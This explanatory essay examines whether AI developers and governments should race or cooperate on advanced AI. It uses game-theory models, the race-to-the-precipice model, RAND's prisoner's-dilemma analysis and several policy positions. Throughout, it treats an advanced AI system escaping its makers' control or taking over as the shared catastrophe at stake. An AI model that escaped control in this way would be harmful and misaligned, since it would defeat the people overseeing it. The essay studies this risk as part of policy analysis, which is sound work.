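# Racing or cooperating on advanced AI: how alignment difficulty and the size of the lead decide which is safer

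## What is the choice between racing and cooperating, and what does it depend on?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Many of the people building these systems think one could escape its makers' control, but they disagree about what to do. A developer that takes the danger seriously can try to build such a system before a less careful rival does, or it can try to agree with its rivals that all of them will slow down. Governments face the same choice on behalf of the companies they regulate. Researchers have studied the problem formally since the race-to-the-precipice model of 2013. It became a pressing political question in September 2026, when, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam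 Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said that AI development needs to slow down. That same week, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top item on the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. If it fails, they can lose control of an advanced AI system, a disaster that harms every party to the race, including the winner. In an ordinary technology race, a losing company loses money to the winner. The usual advice about competition doesn't apply to the AI race because the parties can all lose together.

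The choice between racing and cooperating depends mainly on alignment difficulty and the size of the lead. Alignment difficulty is how much extra time and effort a developer needs before a powerful AI system is safe to run. The lead is how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, in months or in a model's units of capability, and a lead at or near zero is called parity. The two are easier to compare when both are measured in time. A developer that is six months ahead can do three more months of safety work and still finish first, but it can't if it needs two more years. Hard alignment means alignment that needs more time than the lead provides, so the same technical problem can be hard for a leader with a three-month lead and manageable for one with a three-year lead.

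### Why people who share the fear still split

The case for a large lead rests partly on distrust of the rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, proposes that the US and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China through tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic fears automated repression and a shift in military power if the Chinese Communist Party gets the best systems. It also thinks that Chinese labs take less care, since by its count only 3 of the 13 top labs there had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that without a lead "there's this racing dynamic", and the US finds it hard to restrict dangerous systems when any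 restriction might let China jump ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this whole line of thought. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the site that supplements their book, they argue that present techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but a superintelligent system leaves no room for error. If nobody can align such a system, it makes no difference who builds it. *Against Racing to AGI* supports a similar policy with less absolute claims. It argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) increases catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to work, and that the winner may not end up dominating the losers anyway.

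A little arithmetic shows where these people disagree. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet with a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of gaining 20 has an expected value of −10 + 18 = 8.

Now count disaster as 0 and a party's own safe success as 1. Enmity, written *e*, is how much worse a rival's safe success is for a party than its own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as disaster), which makes the rival's safe success worth 1 − *e*. Suppose that whoever wins runs the same probability *p* of disaster. Then winning is worth 1 − *p*, losing is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), and the advantage of being the one who wins is the difference:

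(1 − *p*) × *e*

If someone with an enmity of 0.5 puts the chance of disaster, *p*, at 10%, winning is worth 0.45 more to them than losing, which is nearly half of everything at stake. If they put it at 95%, the difference is only 0.025, and almost any step that lowers *p* is a better use of effort than getting ahead. So Yudkowsky and Soares can think as badly of the Chinese Communist Party as Anthropic does and still find the race pointless.

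If the careful developer is also the safer one, as advocates of a lead usually believe, the advantage of winning is larger than it is under equal risk. With a 10% risk for the careful developer and 30% for its rival, winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the advantage grows to 0.55.

The bet above, which risks a loss of 100 for a gain of 20, has an expected value of zero when the chance of losing is one in six. This is the point of indifference between the optimist and the pessimist. The break-even credence in an AI race is the corresponding probability of hard alignment, or of disaster, above which racing is worse than the alternative. Its value depends on what that alternative is, and there are at least two quite different ones.

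### Racing, pausing alone and pausing together

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. Pausing means stopping capability development, and pacing means limiting it to the speed of safety work. Amodei (2026) calls for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and says explicitly that this does not mean halting model training. Whether a developer acts alone or together with its rivals matters more than whether it pauses or paces.

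A country that pauses alone gives up its lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, roughly estimates the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. If American companies halted, the group thinks China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. So the US could gain about a year of extra time at most by pausing alone, while an agreement that also binds China could provide years and potentially decades.

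How much a year improves safety is much less certain. As an illustration, the group supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation could reduce this to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about how difficult alignment is. Still, the figures show why people who favour a unilateral pause think it is well worth doing but nowhere near enough.

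A government can pause AI development at home without anyone else's consent, and can lift the pause if its rival gets too close. A joint pause needs the agreement of at least one other party, along with auditors and verification that both sides trust. During a joint pause, computing power would also keep accumulating without being used to advance capabilities, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could resume faster than before. Racing, however, may not produce the lead that justifies it. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot currently protect their models from a determined state, and that China might obtain superhuman systems right after the US builds them.

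People often confuse pausing alone with pausing under an agreement. The objection that "China will just overtake us" applies only to pausing alone, because an agreement would hold China to the same limits, although one can doubt that China would sign or comply. Similarly, a treaty might gain decades, but that doesn't justify a unilateral halt, which gains about a year. Amodei's plan separates unilateral steps from coordinated ones. Anthropic commits by itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, then companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments seek a global arrangement as far as they can verify it.

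The difficulty of alignment determines whether extra time is long enough to help. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, drew the complaint that ten years is too short. One critic in the comments explained the disagreement by saying, "I think alignment is way harder than you do", and added that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

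### Two small games

Whether rivals would keep to an agreement is a question for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple model, two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's decision. Holding back can mean pausing or something milder. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield say in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies cooperate when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defect when they fail to. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

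In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and only the comparisons between numbers matter. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1. If both had held back, each would have gotten 3.

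The cell where both race is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in this table because from any other cell, at least one developer does better by switching to racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI governance, gives the two conditions that define the game. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all players prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

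If a penalty takes 3 points from a developer that races while the other holds back, the lone racer gets 2 instead of 5. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, getting 1 rather than 0. This table has two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

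Let *q* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. If holding back alone were worth −2 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 75% sure that B would hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds 3*q* for every *q*, so A does better by racing however confident it is that B will hold back.

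Askell and her co-authors list five factors that favour cooperation, all of which appear in these tables: high trust (a high *q*), a larger reward for joint restraint (the 3), a smaller loss from holding back alone (the 0), a smaller gain from racing alone (the 5 or the 2) and a worse result when everyone races (the 1). In an assurance game, inspectors who can show each side that the other is holding back may be enough for an agreement, but in a prisoner's dilemma inspection alone has no effect, and somebody has to change the payoffs.

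### What the lead does to the choice

Both tables treat the developers as equals, but one developer is usually ahead. The size of its lead has two effects, and choosing between racing and cooperating means weighing them against each other and against alignment difficulty.

A close race gives companies a reason to cut safety work. A company that cuts its safety work to go faster raises its own chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and add that the larger the front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Anthropic expects a close race to affect governments too, which could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

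A large lead leaves time for safety work. A leader that is twelve months ahead can, in principle, spend all twelve on alignment and still be at least level with its rival. But the leader doesn't have to spend the time that way, and if alignment is hard, twelve months won't be enough to finish the work.

It is also unclear whether a lead helps or hurts the chances of an agreement. Anthropic holds that talks with China on safety go best when the US has a large advantage. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues nearly the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest over a powerful military technology is, since cooperation can help both powers get the technology at about the same time. Both could be partly right, because developers may be most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched, and that may also be when they have the most to gain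 from a deal that stops them.

Researchers found long ago that competition makes people take more risks, especially when others bear part of the harm. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that they had not adequately studied when this effect is strong or weak. The paper singles out two factors, how sharply safety trades off against performance and where each state stands in the race.

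## Why would developers cut safety as rivals draw level?

The race-to-the-precipice model answers this with very little mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for how fast its talent, money and other resources would get it there if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, and any value from 0 to a maximum, µ, is equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

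*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That ends the race. With probability *s* the winner's system is safe, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.

As before, a disaster is worth 0, a team's own safe success is worth 1, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The winner's expected payoff is therefore its own safety level, and a loser's is 1 − *e* times the winner's safety level. A loser wants the winner to be careful unless enmity is 1, when the loser gets nothing either way.

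### The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and both know it, so the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the runner-up could win with any safety level below 0.7. At enmity 1, the leader's win is worth nothing to the runner-up, so a nearly 70% chance of winning safely is much better. The leader therefore has to give up some safety to stay ahead, the runner-up responds by giving up more, and both keep cutting safety.

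They stop when overtaking no longer pays. To overtake, the runner-up always has to be at least 0.3 less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth almost *s* − 0.3 to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is better only if

*s* − 0.3 > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > 0.3 ÷ *e*

The leader can choose any safety level up to 0.3 ÷ *e* without losing its place. It has no reason to choose less, because it will win anyway and extra risk only hurts it. For any lead, then:

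leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 at enmity 1, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5 its safety is 0.6, and at enmity 0.3 or below it can be completely safe.

The runner-up affects the result even though it loses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the runner-up's safety level as 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. The two scores are then equal and the leader wins the tie, but it would lose if it took any more precautions. At enmity 1, the runner-up takes no precautions and the leader uses its entire lead for safety. At enmity 0.5, the leader can reach a safety level of 0.6 with a lead of 0.3, because the runner-up is also slowing itself down by taking precautions.

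When teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero. Even two teams that barely mind losing, with an enmity of 0.05, would take no precautions if they were level but every precaution if one were 0.05 ahead. The change is this abrupt because the higher score always wins, so the smallest cut in safety turns a tie into a certain victory. Real races are less predictable, and adding some luck to the model raises safety between level teams well above zero.

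### Enmity and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible capabilities to get the overall risk before anyone knows who will lead. If µ is 1, two random capabilities differ by one third on average. At enmity 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so its safety also averages one third and the risk of disaster is 67%. At enmity 0.5 the risk is 42%. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to one sixth, and the risk at enmity 1 rises to 83%.

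For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to µ, so halving enmity lowers the risk exactly as much as doubling µ. When that ratio, *r*, is at most 1, the risk is *r* − *r*² ÷ 3. At µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.1, the risk is about 10%.

Enmity is probably easier to change than µ, which depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity depends on the stakes as well as on hostility. Even bitter rivals won't give up much safety to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm.

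*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a commitment by AI firms to donate a large share of any extreme profits. Losing matters less if the winner has to give away much of its prize. If enmity is 1 and the winner gives half its profits to causes that the other firms value as highly as their own success, effective enmity falls to 0.5. With two firms and µ at 1, this lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. If the firms regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls only to 0.625 and the risk to 49%. Bova and colleagues admit that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to break its promise. The clause also does little to reassure a government that is more worried about its rival's army than its profits.

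More competitors don't always add risk. When everyone's capability is known, only the gap between the best two teams matters, so a tenth company adds risk if it is close to the leader but has no effect on the leader's safety if it is far behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams still raise the average risk in this case because they make a close second place more likely.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion from different assumptions. In his model, every player ends up with a product, the least restrained product sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and loosening restrictions improves a player's chance of winning the prize. Two competitors can then be the worst case, because a small loosening is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. This holds only if the prize is fairly small. Under Polborn's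 condition for when a small loosening benefits a player, three competitors are more reckless than two once the gain from winning exceeds the loss from catastrophe, both measured relative to losing but surviving. This corresponds to an enmity above 0.5.

Another paper Polborn co-authored, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches a conclusion closer to the 2013 result. It models a fixed pool of resources split among more and more firms. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took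 part, so they may as well try to win.

The number of firms also determines whether giving each of them more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and precautions. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three firms are competing. These papers disagree about how going from two rivals to several affects safety, but two rivals are not more careful than a single developer in any of them.

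### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

In the 2013 paper's model, teams can lose the incentive to cut safety when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose two teams are in this position, with enmity 1 and µ = 2. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55%, but one in ten of those wins is a disaster, so its chance of a safe win falls slightly, to 49.4%. Both teams therefore keep complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

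Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. In equilibrium each chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ 2. If the rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability. A team with safety *s* then wins if the rival's capability is below 2(*x* − *s*), which has probability *x* − *s* when µ is 2. Its chance of a safe win is *s* × (*x* − *s*), which is largest when *s* is half of *x*. Weak teams take large risks because they would otherwise almost certainly lose, while strong teams can be careful and still usually win. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk is 33%.

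If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk rises from 33% to 42%. The risk rises because a leader that is 1.5 ahead is no safer than one that is 1 ahead, so long leads don't make up for short ones. Without that cap, the average lead of two thirds would give the same 33% risk as before.

The formulas for any number of teams are below, with *k* standing for 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Safety never goes above 1.

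| What teams know | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ ÷ (*en*) | 1 − µ ÷ (*en*); zero once µ reaches *en* |
| Their own, *x* | *x* ÷ *k* | 1 − *n*µ ÷ ((*n* + 1)*k*); once µ exceeds *k*, *k*ⁿ ÷ ((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | lead ÷ *e* (for the leader) | 1 − µ ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)); once µ exceeds *e*, add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams they give these risks:

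| Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it's hard to see how anyone could use this. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013 by saying that AI teams knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A company that has already built several generations of powerful models knows much more than that.

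The last two columns show that making all capabilities known is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own when µ and enmity are high, but safer when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When all capabilities are known, the danger comes from a close second place, which becomes rare much more slowly. This also explains an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If capabilities are private, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

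### Luck changes the answer

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but drop the rule that the higher score always wins. If one of two states has an advantage of *d* in its score, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much luck affects who wins. A developer with an advantage of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity.

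A close race is dangerous mainly when small advantages, rather than luck, reliably decide it. Two equal states each win half the time. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε ÷ 4, and winning is better than losing by *e* × *s*. The cut also adds ε of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ 2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*). With enmity *e* at 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.22 if *m* is 10 and 0.37 if *m* is 6, and they choose complete safety once *m* is below about 2.2.

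Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether disclosure helps. If disclosure shows that rivals are far apart, the laggard gives up and the pressure to cut safety eases. If it shows that they are close, both cut safety drastically. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At *m* = 6, an advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. A little luck quickly removes the reason to cut corners in a close public race, but it hardly changes the behaviour of a state that fears it is weak and can't see its rival. The difference in danger between public and private information doesn't keep growing with *m*, though. With no luck, the 2013 formulas give a 49% risk of disaster in both cases at these values of µ and enmity.

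A real policy would require knowing *m*, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident the participants are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its funding. By this test, AI has become more decisive since the paper came out, because the paper's advice to favour openness early on relied partly on experts who thought human-level AI was decades away.

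The paper's other historical cases are less convincing as evidence. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a dangerous race that public information might have prevented. They contrast it with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Their two examples of public information are the close race that followed Sputnik's launch and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states openly accept being far behind in nuclear weapons.

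These cases show that the model's outcomes are possible, but they don't test the model. The missile race began with a bluff and a badly wrong estimate, while the states in the model know the true odds even when they don't know each other's capabilities. The danger in that race also came from the number of missiles rather than from a state skipping precautions on its own technology.

AI companies choose much of what their rivals learn about them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public about it. The warning lets defenders patch the weakness, but a competitor can also infer from it that the laboratory has made progress. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. He says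 public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so companies do respond to news of each other's progress.

In Ding's model, laboratories with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they lose the most if a rival speeds up. The rival takes this into account and speeds up after only some warnings. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with something to warn about are advanced, and that the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Suppose also that an advanced laboratory loses 2 if the rival speeds up, and any other laboratory loses 1. If a warning is worth 1 to the laboratory before counting its downsides, the rival speeds up after 25% of warnings.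 If a government subsidy raises that value to 2, laboratories publish twice as many warnings and the rival speeds up after 50% of them, so it speeds up four times as often. The mix of laboratories that publish warnings stays the same, so a regulator who looked only at the published warnings would miss the change.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, even though they sometimes speed up a rival, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident. The laboratory would suffer from the accident and from the lost lead, so it warns only when the protection is worth more than both. A large enough subsidy can break this guarantee by paying laboratories to issue warnings that do more harm than good.

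### How µ differs from alignment difficulty

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) added a condition to the abstract: "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". One thing to check is µ, which measures how little a team gains by skimping on safety, though people can easily mistake it for a measure of how easy alignment is. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, which is a lot when µ is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, but very little when µ is 10 and they range from 0 to 10.

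Bova and colleagues read µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Harder alignment lowers µ, but µ can also be low because the teams have similar talent and money. To separate the two, we can assume that complete safety uses up *d* units of capability instead of 1, so that the score is *c* − *d* × *s*. The leader's safety level is then lead ÷ (*d* × *e*). If complete safety takes ten months of work, a three-month lead gives a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1. If it takes twenty months, the same lead gives 0.15, which is the same reduction as halving the lead.

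Whether progress in alignment research makes the race safer depends on the kind of progress. Halving *d* doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. But a breakthrough that lets every team score 0.2 higher at any given level of safety has the same effect as adding 0.2 to every team's capability. The lead doesn't change, so the leader's safety doesn't change, and the teams use the whole benefit to go faster.

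Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes this problem in a related model of the tradeoff between safety and performance. Competition can completely erode the benefit of a safety breakthrough because companies use the breakthrough to build more capable, riskier systems. The exception is a company already getting about as much performance as it can. Its risk falls because it can't turn the breakthrough into more performance. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good among the most careless developers.

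In the model, every unit of safety work is also equally useful. A leader that does 30% of the work removes 30% of the risk, and any team can reach complete safety if it is willing to come last. Someone who thinks that alignment needs a theory nobody has yet will reject both assumptions. If the first 90% of the work removes almost none of the risk, a leader with a safety level of 0.3 is about as dangerous as one that did no safety work. Lead ÷ enmity then limits only how much of the work the leader is willing to do, and the risk could be much higher than the model predicts.

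### Careless losers and a single round

All of the highest risks above come from setting enmity to 1, which is a very strong assumption. It means a team sees a rival's win as no better than a disaster, so gambling on safety puts only its own chance of winning at risk. Developers who say they fear human extinction presumably don't see their rivals this way, although some governments might come closer. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. In later models, disaster can be much worse than losing, which gives even bitter rivals a reason to be careful.

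The 2013 model also makes the race look safer than it is by counting only the winner's precautions. At enmity 1 the runner-up takes none, which is dangerous if it is already testing a powerful system of its own, though harmless if it stops work the moment it loses. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of the total, risk rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so invests less in it. If nobody knows either side's capability, enmity is 1, and the two sides' precautions count equally, then each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless that level was already the maximum.

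Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams would reach the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. But a team that has time to respond to its rivals' cuts also has time to catch up, wait for safer methods or restore its precautions when it sees how dangerous its system is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which states' knowledge grows over time. In that model, parity isn't always the most dangerous position. A capable state that badly wants to win may gamble on an unsafe system because it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

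In a single round, rivals also can't reward each other's restraint or punish its absence. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that secrecy may calm a close race but also makes trust and agreements harder to build. Secrecy looks even worse in a continuing race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden internal capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in such a race.

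## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs penalties to hold, but if it is an assurance game, inspection may be enough. The United States and China would find inspection easier to arrange than penalties, since no authority stands above them to punish cheating.

Opponents of a pause usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence, which is that states might all be better off if they stopped, but each one gains by carrying on. The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen responds to two people who think this way in a LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that governments alert enough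 to fear superintelligence would also see that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind, so they would break any treaty. The other is Hunter Ash, who wrote in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them and can fire back if attacked. If building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it, a country that held back could not retaliate. Ash concludes that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

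Some of the disagreement comes from applying the two labels to different choices. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in military AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. An article in Fortune (2026) compares the two countries' competition to a stag hunt, but the article is partly about trade and avoiding accidental escalation. Two countries could easily be in a prisoner's dilemma over military drones and an assurance game over superintelligence.

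The fact that companies are racing is also weak evidence about which game they are in, because both sides racing is an equilibrium of both games. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, compares the developers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She thinks the distinction between the games matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless. Those excuses hold only if going fast is each developer's best move.

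### When is restraint stable?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, reduces the question to one inequality. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get *A*. The other gets *B*, which is positive because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers war, misuse and loss of control.

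A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Before counting the cost, it therefore gains

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. One country's expected payoffs are as follows:

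| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, a country whose rival is holding back gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by keeping to the baseline. When *c* is 3, it gets only 5 by accelerating, so neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the rival accelerates, the country gains 2 points by accelerating too, whether *c* is 1 or 3, because the rival has already imposed the cost on everyone and the country's choice affects only who comes first.

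The gain and the cost also determine how much trust an agreement needs. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain divided by the cost. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, it has to be more than 67% sure. Raising the cost to 10 lowers that threshold to 20%. If the cost is only 2.1, the country has to be about 95% sure, so even a small doubt can break an agreement that both countries would keep if they trusted each other.

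Governments could make an agreement easier by reducing the gain from accelerating. If the first country promised to share the benefits, so that the second got 8 instead of 2, the gain would fall to 0.5 and a cost of 1 would be enough for an assurance game. A cost of 1 would also be enough if acceleration barely affected who won. With *x* at 0.45 and the original payoffs, the gain is only 0.4. Abraham and colleagues also mention that coming second might be an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's efforts. The gain would then be negative, and neither country would have a reason to accelerate, whatever the other did.

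Despite its title, the RAND report says that the AGI race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether both countries believe the risks exceed the benefits of being first. It assumes that they hold the same beliefs. It also models a choice of pace rather than a pause, so somebody still builds AGI when both countries hold back. The baseline pace never incurs the cost *c*, but someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work would not accept that a slightly more careful race avoids that cost entirely.

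### Does a bigger prize also mean a bigger danger?

In the RAND game, a country can increase the prize without changing the cost. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that for superintelligence the two rise together. Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build it gets a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and work out what else would follow from them.

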